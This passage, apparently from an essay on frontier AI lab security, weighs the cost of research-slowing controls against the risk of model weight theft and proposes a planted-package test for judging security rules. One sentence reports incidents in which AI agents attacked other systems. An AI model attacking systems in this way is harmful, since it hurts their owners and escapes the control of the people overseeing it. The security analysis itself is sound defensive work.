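But security incidents delay training too. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in July, and that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. These incidents involved AI agents attacking other systems, not stolen weights, but a company that found a malicious library in its training image would probably have to stop too. Leaving the example's 16,000 GPUs idle for two weeks would waste about $11 million at $2 per GPU-hour, and the company couldn't get back any weights that had been stolen.

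Suppose the company would lose a six-month lead if its weights were stolen. Controls that slow research by 10% would then be worth the delay only if they cut the yearly chance of theft by at least 22 percentage points, while controls that slow it by 1% would need to cut that chance by only two points. This low threshold is a good argument for restricting outgoing traffic, protecting checkpoint keys and running the planted-package test almost regardless of how likely a theft seems. The case for controls that slow research by 10% depends much more on who is trying to steal the model.

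However, the calculation includes only the company's lead. A thief could remove the model's safeguards and use the model to harm people who had no say in the company's decision, so the company should accept more delay than its own interests justify.

The planted-package test can help a company decide which security rules are worth the delays they cause. If a rule slows work and the package gets just as far with it as without it, the company should consider relaxing the rule, unless it protects against something the test doesn't cover, such as a dishonest employee.
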